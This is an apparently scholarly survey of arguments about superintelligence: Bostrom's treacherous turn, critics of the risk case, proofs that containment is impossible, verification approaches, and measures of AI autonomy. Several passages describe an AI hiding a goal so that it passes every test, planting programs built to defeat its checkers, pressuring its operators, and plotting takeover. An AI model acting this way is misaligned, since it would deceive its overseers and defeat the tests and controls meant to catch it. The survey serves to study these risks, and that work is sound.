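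The loss of evidence is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a system has the same unknown chance $p$ of failing on each occasion. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this equal to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. After 10,000, the figure is 0.03 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the system behaves differently after release, the 0.3 per cent limit applies only to its failure rate in tests.

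How much engineers can learn from clean tests depends on how well the system can deceive them. Suppose they initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a serious fault. If the fault is an ordinary one that would spoil one test in a hundred, a thousand clean tests cut that chance to about 1 in 200,000. If the fault is a hidden goal, and the system behaves perfectly whenever it is tested, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many tests it passes. If the system hid its goal less well and gave itself away once in a thousand tests, a thousand clean tests would cut the chance to about 4 per cent.

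The philosopher John Danaher, in a commentary on the book for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, writes that if Bostrom is right, people should be "plagued by doubts" about what an advanced AI might do. But Bostrom discounts only good behaviour that the system has a reason to fake, so it seems that observations could still count against his argument. He suggests setting out bait, such as a fake network socket wired to a shutdown switch, and monitoring the system's internal workings for the moment when it first thinks of deceiving anyone. He also warns that neural networks might be too opaque for such monitoring and that developers might do well to avoid them, but every leading model today is a neural network.

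A strategic treacherous turn also requires a system to recognize that people are testing it and to have goals for what happens after the test. The system therefore needs the same new property that Omohundro's drives require, the ability to include itself in its plans.

### Smarter in what way, and to what effect?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence with superintelligence at the top. He thinks intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly also argues that engineering involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

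Bostrom is vulnerable to the first complaint because he models the growth of intelligence with equations that treat it as a single quantity. But the definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale. A system that does better than another at every task is more capable, however we weight the tasks. Different kinds of thinking make two minds hard to compare only when each is better at something, as with people and squirrels. Whether one system could be better at nearly everything is a factual question, and Kelly's trade-offs are a reason to doubt that one could. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, however, points out that people are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, although evolution cannot have given people a separate faculty for each. Some abilities must therefore be very general.

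Kelly's argument weakens the idea of a threshold, because if intelligence has no single scale, there is no single level to cross. But it also makes past evidence even less useful, because he expects AI minds to be so unlike ours that he recommends thinking of them as artificial aliens. Experience with people or earlier machines would be a poor guide to such minds.

He also argues that intelligence cannot replace experiments. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider, and experiments on living cells can go no faster than the cells grow. This would limit how fast a superintelligence could gain power through science, although it could still use knowledge that people already have.

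The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar objection, that capability is not the same as power, in a talk that MIRI answered point by point in 2017. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking was much cleverer than a cat but could not have forced one into a carrier, and that emus escaped when the Australian army tried to massacre them in the 1930s. MIRI replied that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat, and that people who fought rats with clubs went on to invent traps, poison and rat birth control. Cegłowski is right about the distinction. MIRI's reply describes how a system could turn capability into power, but this depends on access, such as an internet connection and money, that people may or may not provide.

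Cegłowski also described a brilliant roommate who did little but play computer games, and suggested that a brilliant machine might be just as unambitious. MIRI accepts that limited ambition is possible and would be safer, but says that maximising is "easier to specify than laziness" and that companies have no commercial reason to build a lazy machine. Cegłowski also remarked that people who can't build a secure webcam will not get superintelligence right first time. MIRI replies that developers shouldn't try to, and should instead aim for systems that have limited tasks and tolerate mistakes. This is a real concession, because the plan no longer depends on a perfect first attempt.

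### Superintelligence without an agent

Bostrom's argument concerns a single system that pursues a goal. Drexler, an engineer whose plan for confining superhuman machines Vinge had rejected in 1993, questions the need to build one in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating a document or designing a part. Some of them develop new services. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could do, and improve quickly, without any one system planning for the whole collection.

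Drexler also separates learning from competence. Definitions of superintelligence usually describe what a system can do, while "intelligence" often means the capacity to learn. A baby learns very well but can do almost nothing, and a calculator does arithmetic well but can't learn. Developers can train a system in one place, stop the training and release only the trained version, so the system doesn't have to learn while it works. It is easy to imagine a superintelligence that learns and changes itself as it acts because people learn and act with the same brain. A superhuman translator might know a great deal about the world and still have no task except translating the text it is given.

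On this view, superintelligence is an enormous and varied collection of narrow AI systems, with no new property that sets it apart. Engineers also regain some of the lost evidence, because they can test a translation service on translation. They also learn something from testing services against one another, and Drexler argues that collusion between services would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

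Much of the reply to Drexler comes from his own list of risks. He warns that AI services could help someone build the dangerous kind of agent or give bad actors new powers, and he says that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging in the whole collection need further study. He claims only that his proposals "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling AGI. Customers also have a reason to prefer agents, because a system that plans saves them the planning they would have to do with separate services. Companies now sell AI agents for that reason, so Drexler's model describes a choice developers could make more than it forecasts what they will do.

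### Correction along the way, or coexistence

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) accepts that nobody has solved the control problem but denies that this is a reason for delay, because he thinks progress in AI will itself produce the solution. He likens the problem to making an electric car that can go 600 kilometres on one charge. Nobody could do this in early 2016, but battery engineers had good reason to expect success if they carried on as they were. He contrasts this with fetching a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the past, which there was no reason to expect anyone would ever do.

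Agar bases this on the claim that agency comes in degrees. Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. He expects the first machines with goals of their own to be similarly clumsy. A cancer-research AI that formed the goal of giving people cancer might start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and its programmers would notice and correct it. By the time machines became sophisticated agents, they would have had something like a moral upbringing, and other machines would monitor them.

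If agency does develop this slowly, Agar has a good answer to the idea that people get only one chance. His comparison with batteries is weaker, because a battery cannot mislead a driver who tests its range by driving until it is flat. Correcting clumsy machines removes the faults people can see, but the result might be a machine with good goals or one that has learned which faults people notice. Agar's account challenges the idea of a sudden threshold, but it assumes that lessons from the clumsy stage carry over to the sophisticated one, and the treacherous turn calls that assumption into question.

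Another philosopher, Wolfhart Totschnig, thinks Bostrom is wrong to treat the problem as technical. In his view, the task will be the political one of living peacefully with other intelligent agents when each side can hurt the other. He thinks trying to control such agents might provoke the catastrophe that control is meant to prevent.

Bostrom had considered something similar. A charitable foundation may be more powerful than the billionaire who set it up, yet it obeys the law and pays its staff properly because courts and employees could make trouble for it. Bostrom points out that this works only while there is a balance of power. Totschnig's peace would therefore also have a threshold, the point at which one side could no longer be hurt. The disagreement is about whether one system gains a decisive strategic advantage. Politics may matter more than engineering if many systems of similar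 strength develop together, but a system that pulls far ahead has nobody it needs to bargain with.

### Missing quantities

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), AI Impacts founder Katja Grace reduces the argument to three claims: superhuman AI will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad, and systems with bad goals will probably get their way. She finds gaps in all three, mostly quantities that the argument leaves unspecified.

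Systems can pursue goals to different degrees. A thermostat does so only a little, a better one might also open the windows, and an extreme one would build a mining empire to keep the room at the right temperature. Only a system near that extreme has the alarming drives, and customers may prefer one that stops well short of it. A system's goals can also differ slightly from human ones without disaster, just as people's goals differ from each other's. Earlier writers had warned that leaving out a single human value, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that leaving out the nose would ruin a drawing of a face, but AI that learns from photographs hardly ever leaves it out. If machines learn values from examples as well as they learn faces, the errors may be small.

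The comparison with faces is reassuring about goals that someone would otherwise have to write by hand, as in Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation, but less so about a powerful optimiser. A program that draws typical faces stays close to its examples, while one that searches for the highest-scoring face may find something no person would recognise as a face. Grace also makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have learned the right values, when its real goals could be almost anything.

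Her argument about power is stronger. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while an average person today can order drinks from across an ocean, because people pool and store what they discover. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann on the staff. A machine somewhat smarter than one person is therefore still far from outdoing a society. MIRI had already answered a version of this point from Cegłowski by arguing that a computer that runs one Einstein can run a village of them, and that all of them can know whatever one learns. That answer works only with enough hardware, so the outcome depends on the total amount of thinking that machines do and on whose behalf they do it. Grace notes that the usual argument leaves this out.

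Finally, Grace replaces "AI" with "corporations" and finds that most of the argument still works. Companies pursue goals that do not match everyone else's, and large companies can do far more than any individual. They cause serious problems but have not ended the world. A defender might say that companies are made of people, who can refuse orders or go to court, and that companies are neither very clever nor very consistent. Grace replies that the argument for AI risk should then mention these differences. The danger would then begin at a threshold that depends on how much an organisation needs human cooperation, and a company that replaced its whole staff with AI would move towards that threshold without any single system becoming superintelligent. Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern but that the argument does not make catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

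### Yudkowsky and Ngo on generality

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, held a long written debate that touched on how AI becomes general. Ngo thought the abilities that make a system dangerous could grow gradually, so AI might become very useful for intellectual work, including alignment research, while people could still manage it. Yudkowsky thought general problem-solving has a deep common core, and that any system with enough of it will improve itself until it is superintelligent.

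Yudkowsky was confident that the threshold exists but much less sure where it is. He thought it was not very far above human level and possibly below it. He believed that a von Neumann who could think at high speed, read his own source code and test altered copies of himself would very probably be past it, but he was less certain about lower levels of ability. He treated it as a separate question whether AI would also improve quickly just because developers trained larger models for longer. He held the same view in his 2025 book with Nate Soares.

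Little evidence available in 2021 could settle the matter. Grace notes that chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion only in 1997, so AI took about four decades to cross the human range. That favours gradual progress, but Yudkowsky's edge is supposed to be the point where a system can use its abilities to redesign itself, and a chess program can't do that with its skill at chess.

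Even Yudkowsky expected some warning signs. He put the chance at more than 50 per cent that a system would realise it could gain by taking over before it realised it should hide this. It would then plot openly for a while. When the open plotting stopped, he expected its developers to conclude that their latest fix had worked.

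## 2016–2021: attempts to prove that superintelligence cannot be contained

While Bostrom and his critics argued about what a superintelligence might do, a group of computer scientists tried to settle part of the dispute with a theorem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) claimed in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that the known limits of computing make containment impossible in principle. A journal published a revised version in 2021, and the Max Planck Society announced it to the public under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The proof is short and correct, but it establishes much less than the headline suggests.

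### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. For example, a program that counts down from ten to zero will finish, but one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 until the total is negative will run forever.

Running the program doesn't always settle the matter, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow. Reading the code may not help either. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the safe will ever open.

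In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. Suppose a perfect checker could do this. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. Contrary runs for ever if the checker outputs "stops", and stops if the checker outputs "runs for ever". When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong, and a perfect checker cannot exist.

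### From stopping to harming

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this result to prove their own:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm could always tell whether a program will harm people when it runs on a given input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I with no connection to the outside world and then does something harmful.
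3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T stops.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops on I.
5. This would work for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

It follows that any procedure for deciding whether programs will harm people must, for at least one program, give a wrong answer or never answer. A particular program may still be possible to assess. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

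Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver problem to show how hard containment would be. The problem asks how many steps a very simple machine of a given size can take before it stops. No single method can solve it for every size, but it has since been solved for machines with five internal states. Alfonseca and colleagues had noted that about 40 of these machines had resisted every attempt to prove that they run for ever. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) decided whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, in a proof that a computer checked. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps.

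The result also depends on the paper's definition of containment, under which a machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The proof rules out only a gatekeeper that blocks every harmful program and lets every harmless one through. A gatekeeper that refused to run any program at all is still possible, and it would prevent all the harm those programs could do. The 2021 version is more careful than the 2016 one. It calls only "total" containment impossible and accepts that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero, which is the same standard engineers use to certify aircraft.

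### Why superintelligence in particular?

None of the five steps refers to intelligence. To connect them with superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. They also assume that at least one of the operations available to it harms people. If it can run any program, they reason, predicting what it will do is as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

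Ordinary laptops can also run any program, with enough memory. So can people, as the paper notes by quoting Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". But people do not pick programs at random, and CSER argues that an AI need not either. Its designers could build it not to run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

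Alfonseca and colleagues also admit that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't start a nuclear war, although people use smartphones without worrying about this. They doubt that people could be as confident in practice about superintelligence, because it is harder to make assumptions about systems that learn and adapt. This worry about losing evidence is reasonable, but it does not follow from the theorem, which applies equally to smartphones and superintelligence.

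Alfonseca and colleagues also infer from Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of Turing's result, that people may not even know when superintelligence has arrived. The theorem implies that if some programs have a given feature of behaviour and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that feature. They reason that no procedure can therefore detect intelligence in every program. But no procedure can detect skill at chess in every program either, and people easily recognised that Deep Blue had it.

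### Programs built to be checked

Engineers can write programs in a form that makes checking easy and reject everything else, so they do not have to judge every possible program. One reply to the forum question *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* mentions programming languages such as Coq and Idris, whose built-in rules guarantee certain properties of every program they accept. Pérez-Acle gives an example already in wide use, the eBPF verifier, which admits an extension into the core of an operating system only if it can prove the extension safe. It rejects some harmless extensions, which programmers then rewrite.

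In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to AI. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but propose starting with a few components already proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. Engineers could build an unlimited number of systems this way without having to analyse any finished one from scratch.

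Their simplest example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers. It performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always stops. Engineers can then add a "judge" program that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The combined system satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the network has learned. The guarantee can fail if someone puts the network in a loop, as developers do when they turn a language model into an agent, because the loop might never end and the judge has checked only single outputs. Capping the number of steps ensures that the agent stops, and the judge can then check the result.

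The judge is hard to write. Melo and colleagues illustrate the filter with an image classifier whose output must lie between 0 and 1, a check that takes one line of code. The rule that two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track is also precise. Nobody can write a comparable rule for "does not harm people", and a proof of safety needs one. In practice this separates narrow systems from general ones, since a narrow task usually has a narrower definition of failure. But this is a problem of specification, and it grows gradually as a system takes on more kinds of work.

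Alfonseca and colleagues reject verification for a related reason. They argue that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would need to take the state of the world as input to help with epidemics or climate change. This argument has some force, because a system restricted enough to verify might be too restricted to be worth building. But how much usefulness a system must lose to be verifiable is an engineering question that cannot be answered with computability theory.

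### Finite machines and deliberate trouble

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. A computer with $m$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^m$ different states. If it runs for more than $2^m$ steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat itself forever. In principle, we can therefore decide whether a real computer will halt by running it for long enough. This is impractical because even 300 bits allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has billions of bits.

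Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program and watching it. The proof gives Contrary a deadline. The new program runs the checker on itself. If the checker approves it before the deadline, the program does the forbidden thing, and if the checker rejects it, the program does nothing. Any checker that answers before the deadline is therefore wrong about this program.

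Such programs rarely arise by accident. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and tested them by running each for a limited number of steps. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. However, seven of eight checkers were wrong every time about programs written specifically to defeat them. The only checker that was right ran each program for the full time allowed.

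This makes the theorem more relevant to a capable and hostile AI than to ordinary software. Random code almost never contains a trap for its checker, but a treacherous system could set one on purpose. A cautious checker can still defeat the trap by rejecting any program it cannot prove safe. However, it will also reject some useful programs, and a system trying to pressure its operators could make sure that many were rejected.

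### Yampolskiy's wider case

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) tries to show that control fails however people define it. He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

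His proof covers only explicit control. If a machine is given the order "Disobey!", obeying it means disobeying it and disobeying it means obeying it, so no machine can carry out every possible order. This is also true of soldiers and dogs, and it has nothing to do with how capable the machine is. A calculator displays an error message when asked to divide by zero, and an AI could respond to a contradictory order in the same way without anyone losing control of it.

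For the other three kinds of control, Yampolskiy offers arguments rather than proofs. He says that delegated control puts the AI in charge, and that implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either. He also claims that an ideal adviser would need values different from ours, because one with the same values "would not be very useful". But a doctor who shares a patient's goal of getting better is still useful, because the doctor knows more about medicine.

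Yampolskiy supports the case with results from other fields. In control theory, which studies how to steer machines and other changing systems, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved that the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence, because they cannot model one. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and a much cruder one may be enough for a particular job. For example, a circuit breaker protects a house from a computer that draws too much current without modeling what the computer is calculating.

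Yampolskiy distinguishes between narrow AI and superintelligence. He accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he aims his argument at the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He also demands complete certainty, because he considers partial safety worthless when human survival is at stake. Anyone who accepts that standard needs no argument beyond the halting problem, since no general method offers certainty. Most people do not apply that standard to other mortal dangers, such as nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, where they try to make disaster less likely. His case for treating AI differently depends on how likely disaster is and how much precautions would help, which impossibility theorems do not estimate.

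### Newer theorems, and where they draw the line

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the boldest recent claim. It accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is narrow.

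Much of this line between narrow AI and AGI comes from the definitions. Gumbau Mezquita's AGI can run any program and rewrite itself without restriction, so a system that outperformed people at everything would count as narrow once its makers froze its code. The conclusion also goes further than the theorem. If a system alternated forever between two versions that engineers had proved safe, it would never stop changing, but its safety certificate would remain valid. Engineers could also reject any change that did not come with a proof of safety. The theorem rules out a general test that could always predict correctly whether a system would remain safe while allowing it to change itself in any way.

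Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, place a limit near human level on what an AI can do. They imagine an AI that never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and people who trust it for that reason. They write a program that runs for ever if the AI declares that the program will stop, and otherwise stops at once. The AI cannot truthfully make that declaration, so the program stops. People who trust the AI can prove this in a few lines, while the AI has to abstain. The same argument applies to any narrow program that only checks other programs. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions of accuracy, trust or human-level reasoning could avoid the conflict.

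Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports a result by Agarwal that checking an alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard even for simple layered networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Großmann thinks that alignment has no general solution, but cautions that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

No theorem so far marks a line between narrow AI and superintelligence. The closest is another result of Pérez-Acle's, that a checker that is always right about programs using $m$ bits of memory must itself use more than roughly $m$ bits. Otherwise one of those programs could contain a copy of the checker and do the opposite of whatever it predicted. This is a real threshold, but it depends on the gap between the checker and the program, so it applies to a pocket calculator checking a laptop as much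 as to people checking a superintelligence. It also applies only to checkers that must reach a verdict on every program without help. In a method called proof-carrying code, the program comes with a proof of its own safety, which a small checker can confirm even if it could never have found the proof itself. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs may make this method easier to use, but someone will still have to define "safe".

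## 2017–2026: AI that learns new skills and acts without human direction

No theorem separates superintelligence from narrow AI, but certain abilities might distinguish the two. People who expect superintelligence to differ in kind often say it would learn new skills without a teacher and act without waiting for instructions. Narrow programs have had a version of the first ability for decades. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a program by IBM's Gerald Tesauro, learned strong backgammon by playing against itself, and by 2017 the same approach had produced superhuman play at Go and chess.

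### Superhuman play without human games

AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by studying games between strong human players. Its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) began with only the rules and random moves. It uses a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, written $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast $v$ of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It improves by repeating three steps:

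1. Before each move, a search tries out about 1,600 continuations, guided by the network's guesses. Looking ahead corrects some of those guesses, so the search ends with better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
2. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$, the numbers that determine its output, to make the following quantity smaller:

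$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $(z-v)^2$ penalises wrong forecasts, $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}$ penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search found, and $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ discourages large weights, which helps stop the network memorising particular games. The network learns to guess at once what it previously needed a search to find, so the next search starts from better guesses. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days it won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a much stronger version.

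AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after about four hours of training, with thousands of specialised chips generating its practice games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Chess players complained that DeepMind had run Stockfish on unfavourable settings, but AlphaZero also won a fairer match of 1,000 games, with 155 wins and 6 losses. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero was much better at choosing which positions to examine.

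The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. "General" here describes the learning method. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. Each trained network is as narrow as Deep Blue, though nobody taught it any openings.

AlphaZero is a narrow AI that taught itself, so self-teaching cannot be the property that sets superintelligence apart. But it learned under unusually favorable conditions. It could simulate games perfectly from the rules, every game ended with a clear result, and losing a million games did no harm. Someone learning to run a hospital has none of these advantages.

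### Learning from a prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in their prompt, the text a user gives them. Researchers call this in-context learning. If a user types several English words, each followed by its translation, and then one more English word, the model will translate the last word. Its weights do not change. In training, the model learned to predict the next word in many texts, and noticing patterns earlier in a text helps with that.

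*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much solved examples in the prompt helped GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. GPT-3 got 34 per cent of three-digit additions right without examples and 80 per cent with them. It had seen plenty of arithmetic in training, so the examples may have shown it which task to do rather than how to do it. A harder test used Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a Kalamang grammar book, a word list and some example sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, which looks much more like learning something new.

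In-context learning separates today's general models from older narrow programs such as chess networks, which cannot do it. But GPT-3 had this ability in 2020 and was far from superhuman, so it does not separate superintelligence from today's general models.

A model loses what it learns this way once the prompt is gone, and developers in 2026 have two main ways to make it last. They can have the model save notes and read them later, which works for facts and instructions but is a clumsy way to store a skill. Or they can train the next version on what earlier ones did. OpenAI, for instance, uses large runs of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to build new abilities into future versions of its Astra models. Neither method is much like how a nurse or carpenter improves over years of work.

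Continual learning of that sort would matter for control even in a system far less capable than a superintelligence. If a model's weights kept changing during use, its test results would describe an earlier version and be weaker evidence of how the current one behaves. The same is true of a spam filter that retrains itself every night.

### Open-endedness

Superintelligence might instead require learning that never runs out of new things to find. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this case and define the property precisely. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another, such as designs or proofs, and tries to predict what comes later. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The system is open-ended for that observer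 if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for any $t$ and any later item $T$, there is a still later item $T'$ with $\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$. Someone who stops watching will eventually make worse predictions.
- Learnability: if $t < t' < T$, then $\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T)$. Watching for longer improves the prediction.

Anyone who has watched a clock for a day can predict it forever, so it fails on novelty. A machine that prints random numbers fails on learnability, because watching it doesn't make the next number easier to predict. The history of science seems to meet both conditions. A physicist in 1850 could not have predicted quantum mechanics, but could have learned it by following the next eighty years of work.

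The argument for open-endedness is that a superhuman system must discover things people don't already know, and that people must be able to learn from those discoveries for the system to be of much use to them. This is plausible for research, but less so for superhuman translation or driving. Open-endedness also doesn't distinguish superintelligence from narrow AI, since Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it found moves that surprised professionals, who then learned from them.

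The definition is more useful for explaining how evidence about a system goes out of date. Novelty means that a fixed record of the system's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour less and less well. People who keep watching can partly catch up because the system is also learnable, but supervisors would have to go on studying it for as long as it ran. Learnability also depends on the observer, so a system could remain learnable for other machines long after people could no longer follow it.

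### What digital minds can do that brains cannot

DeepMind's list of digital advantages suggests another set of candidates. Genewein and colleagues name six, and narrow programs already have all of them.

| Advantage | What it allows | Example in narrow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | Taking in several books in seconds | A spam filter scanning thousands of messages |
| Fast internal processing | Thinking more quickly, or along more lines at once | Stockfish examining 70 million positions a second |
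| Large working memory | Holding and recalling far more than a person can | Chess programs consulting stored tables of solved endgames |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer | The same chess program running on a phone or a server |
| Exact copying | Duplicating everything a system has learned | Laboratories running their own copies of AlphaFold |
| Shared experience | Training on what many copies have done | AlphaZero learning from games played on thousands of chips |

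All six are much more useful in a general system than in a narrow one. A thousand copies of a chess program can only play more chess, while a thousand copies of an AI that is a competent chemist could divide up a research field.

Genewein and colleagues estimate how many copies of an AI system there might be. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of AI methods about threefold. Together these multiply to 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold. If the trend lasted a decade, ten billion copies could run for every one running today, which is more than the number of people alive. Spending would have to rise about 9,500-fold, which no economy could pay for from today's level. Even with no growth in spending, they expect the cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year, or about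 a million-fold in ten years, so a task that costs a billion dollars now would then cost just under a thousand.

On these figures, machines that are individually no better than human experts could cross the threshold to superintelligence just by outnumbering them, without gaining any new property. The list also includes possible human advantages. Brains may use less energy for the same work, and Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and give out so little information. A machine without that bottleneck might never need such models. Genewein and colleagues also note that recordings of other agents' choices are sometimes not enough for learning to make good choices, because they don't show what would have happened if those agents had chosen differently.

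### How long a task can AI finish?

The second candidate is acting without direction. The autonomy scale described earlier measures how much people let a system do alone. The best-known measure of how much a system could do alone is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

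METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI try each task six times and fits a curve, which one can write as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $P$ is the AI's chance of success, $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $h$ is the horizon, and $k$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, $P$ is one half. Suppose $h$ is 40 hours and $k$ is 0.86. The AI would then succeed on 36 per cent of 80-hour tasks, 64 per cent of 20-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 8-hour tasks. If the curve held that far, it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and someone who wants to leave an AI unsupervised may care more about that figure.

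The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes people. AI systems that succeed are usually several times faster, so METR warns against reading a 40-hour horizon as 40 hours of independent work, as journalists often do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and some tasks are much harder for a system than others of the same length. On tasks of around two hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

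METR published its newest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to figures from The Information, repeated in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

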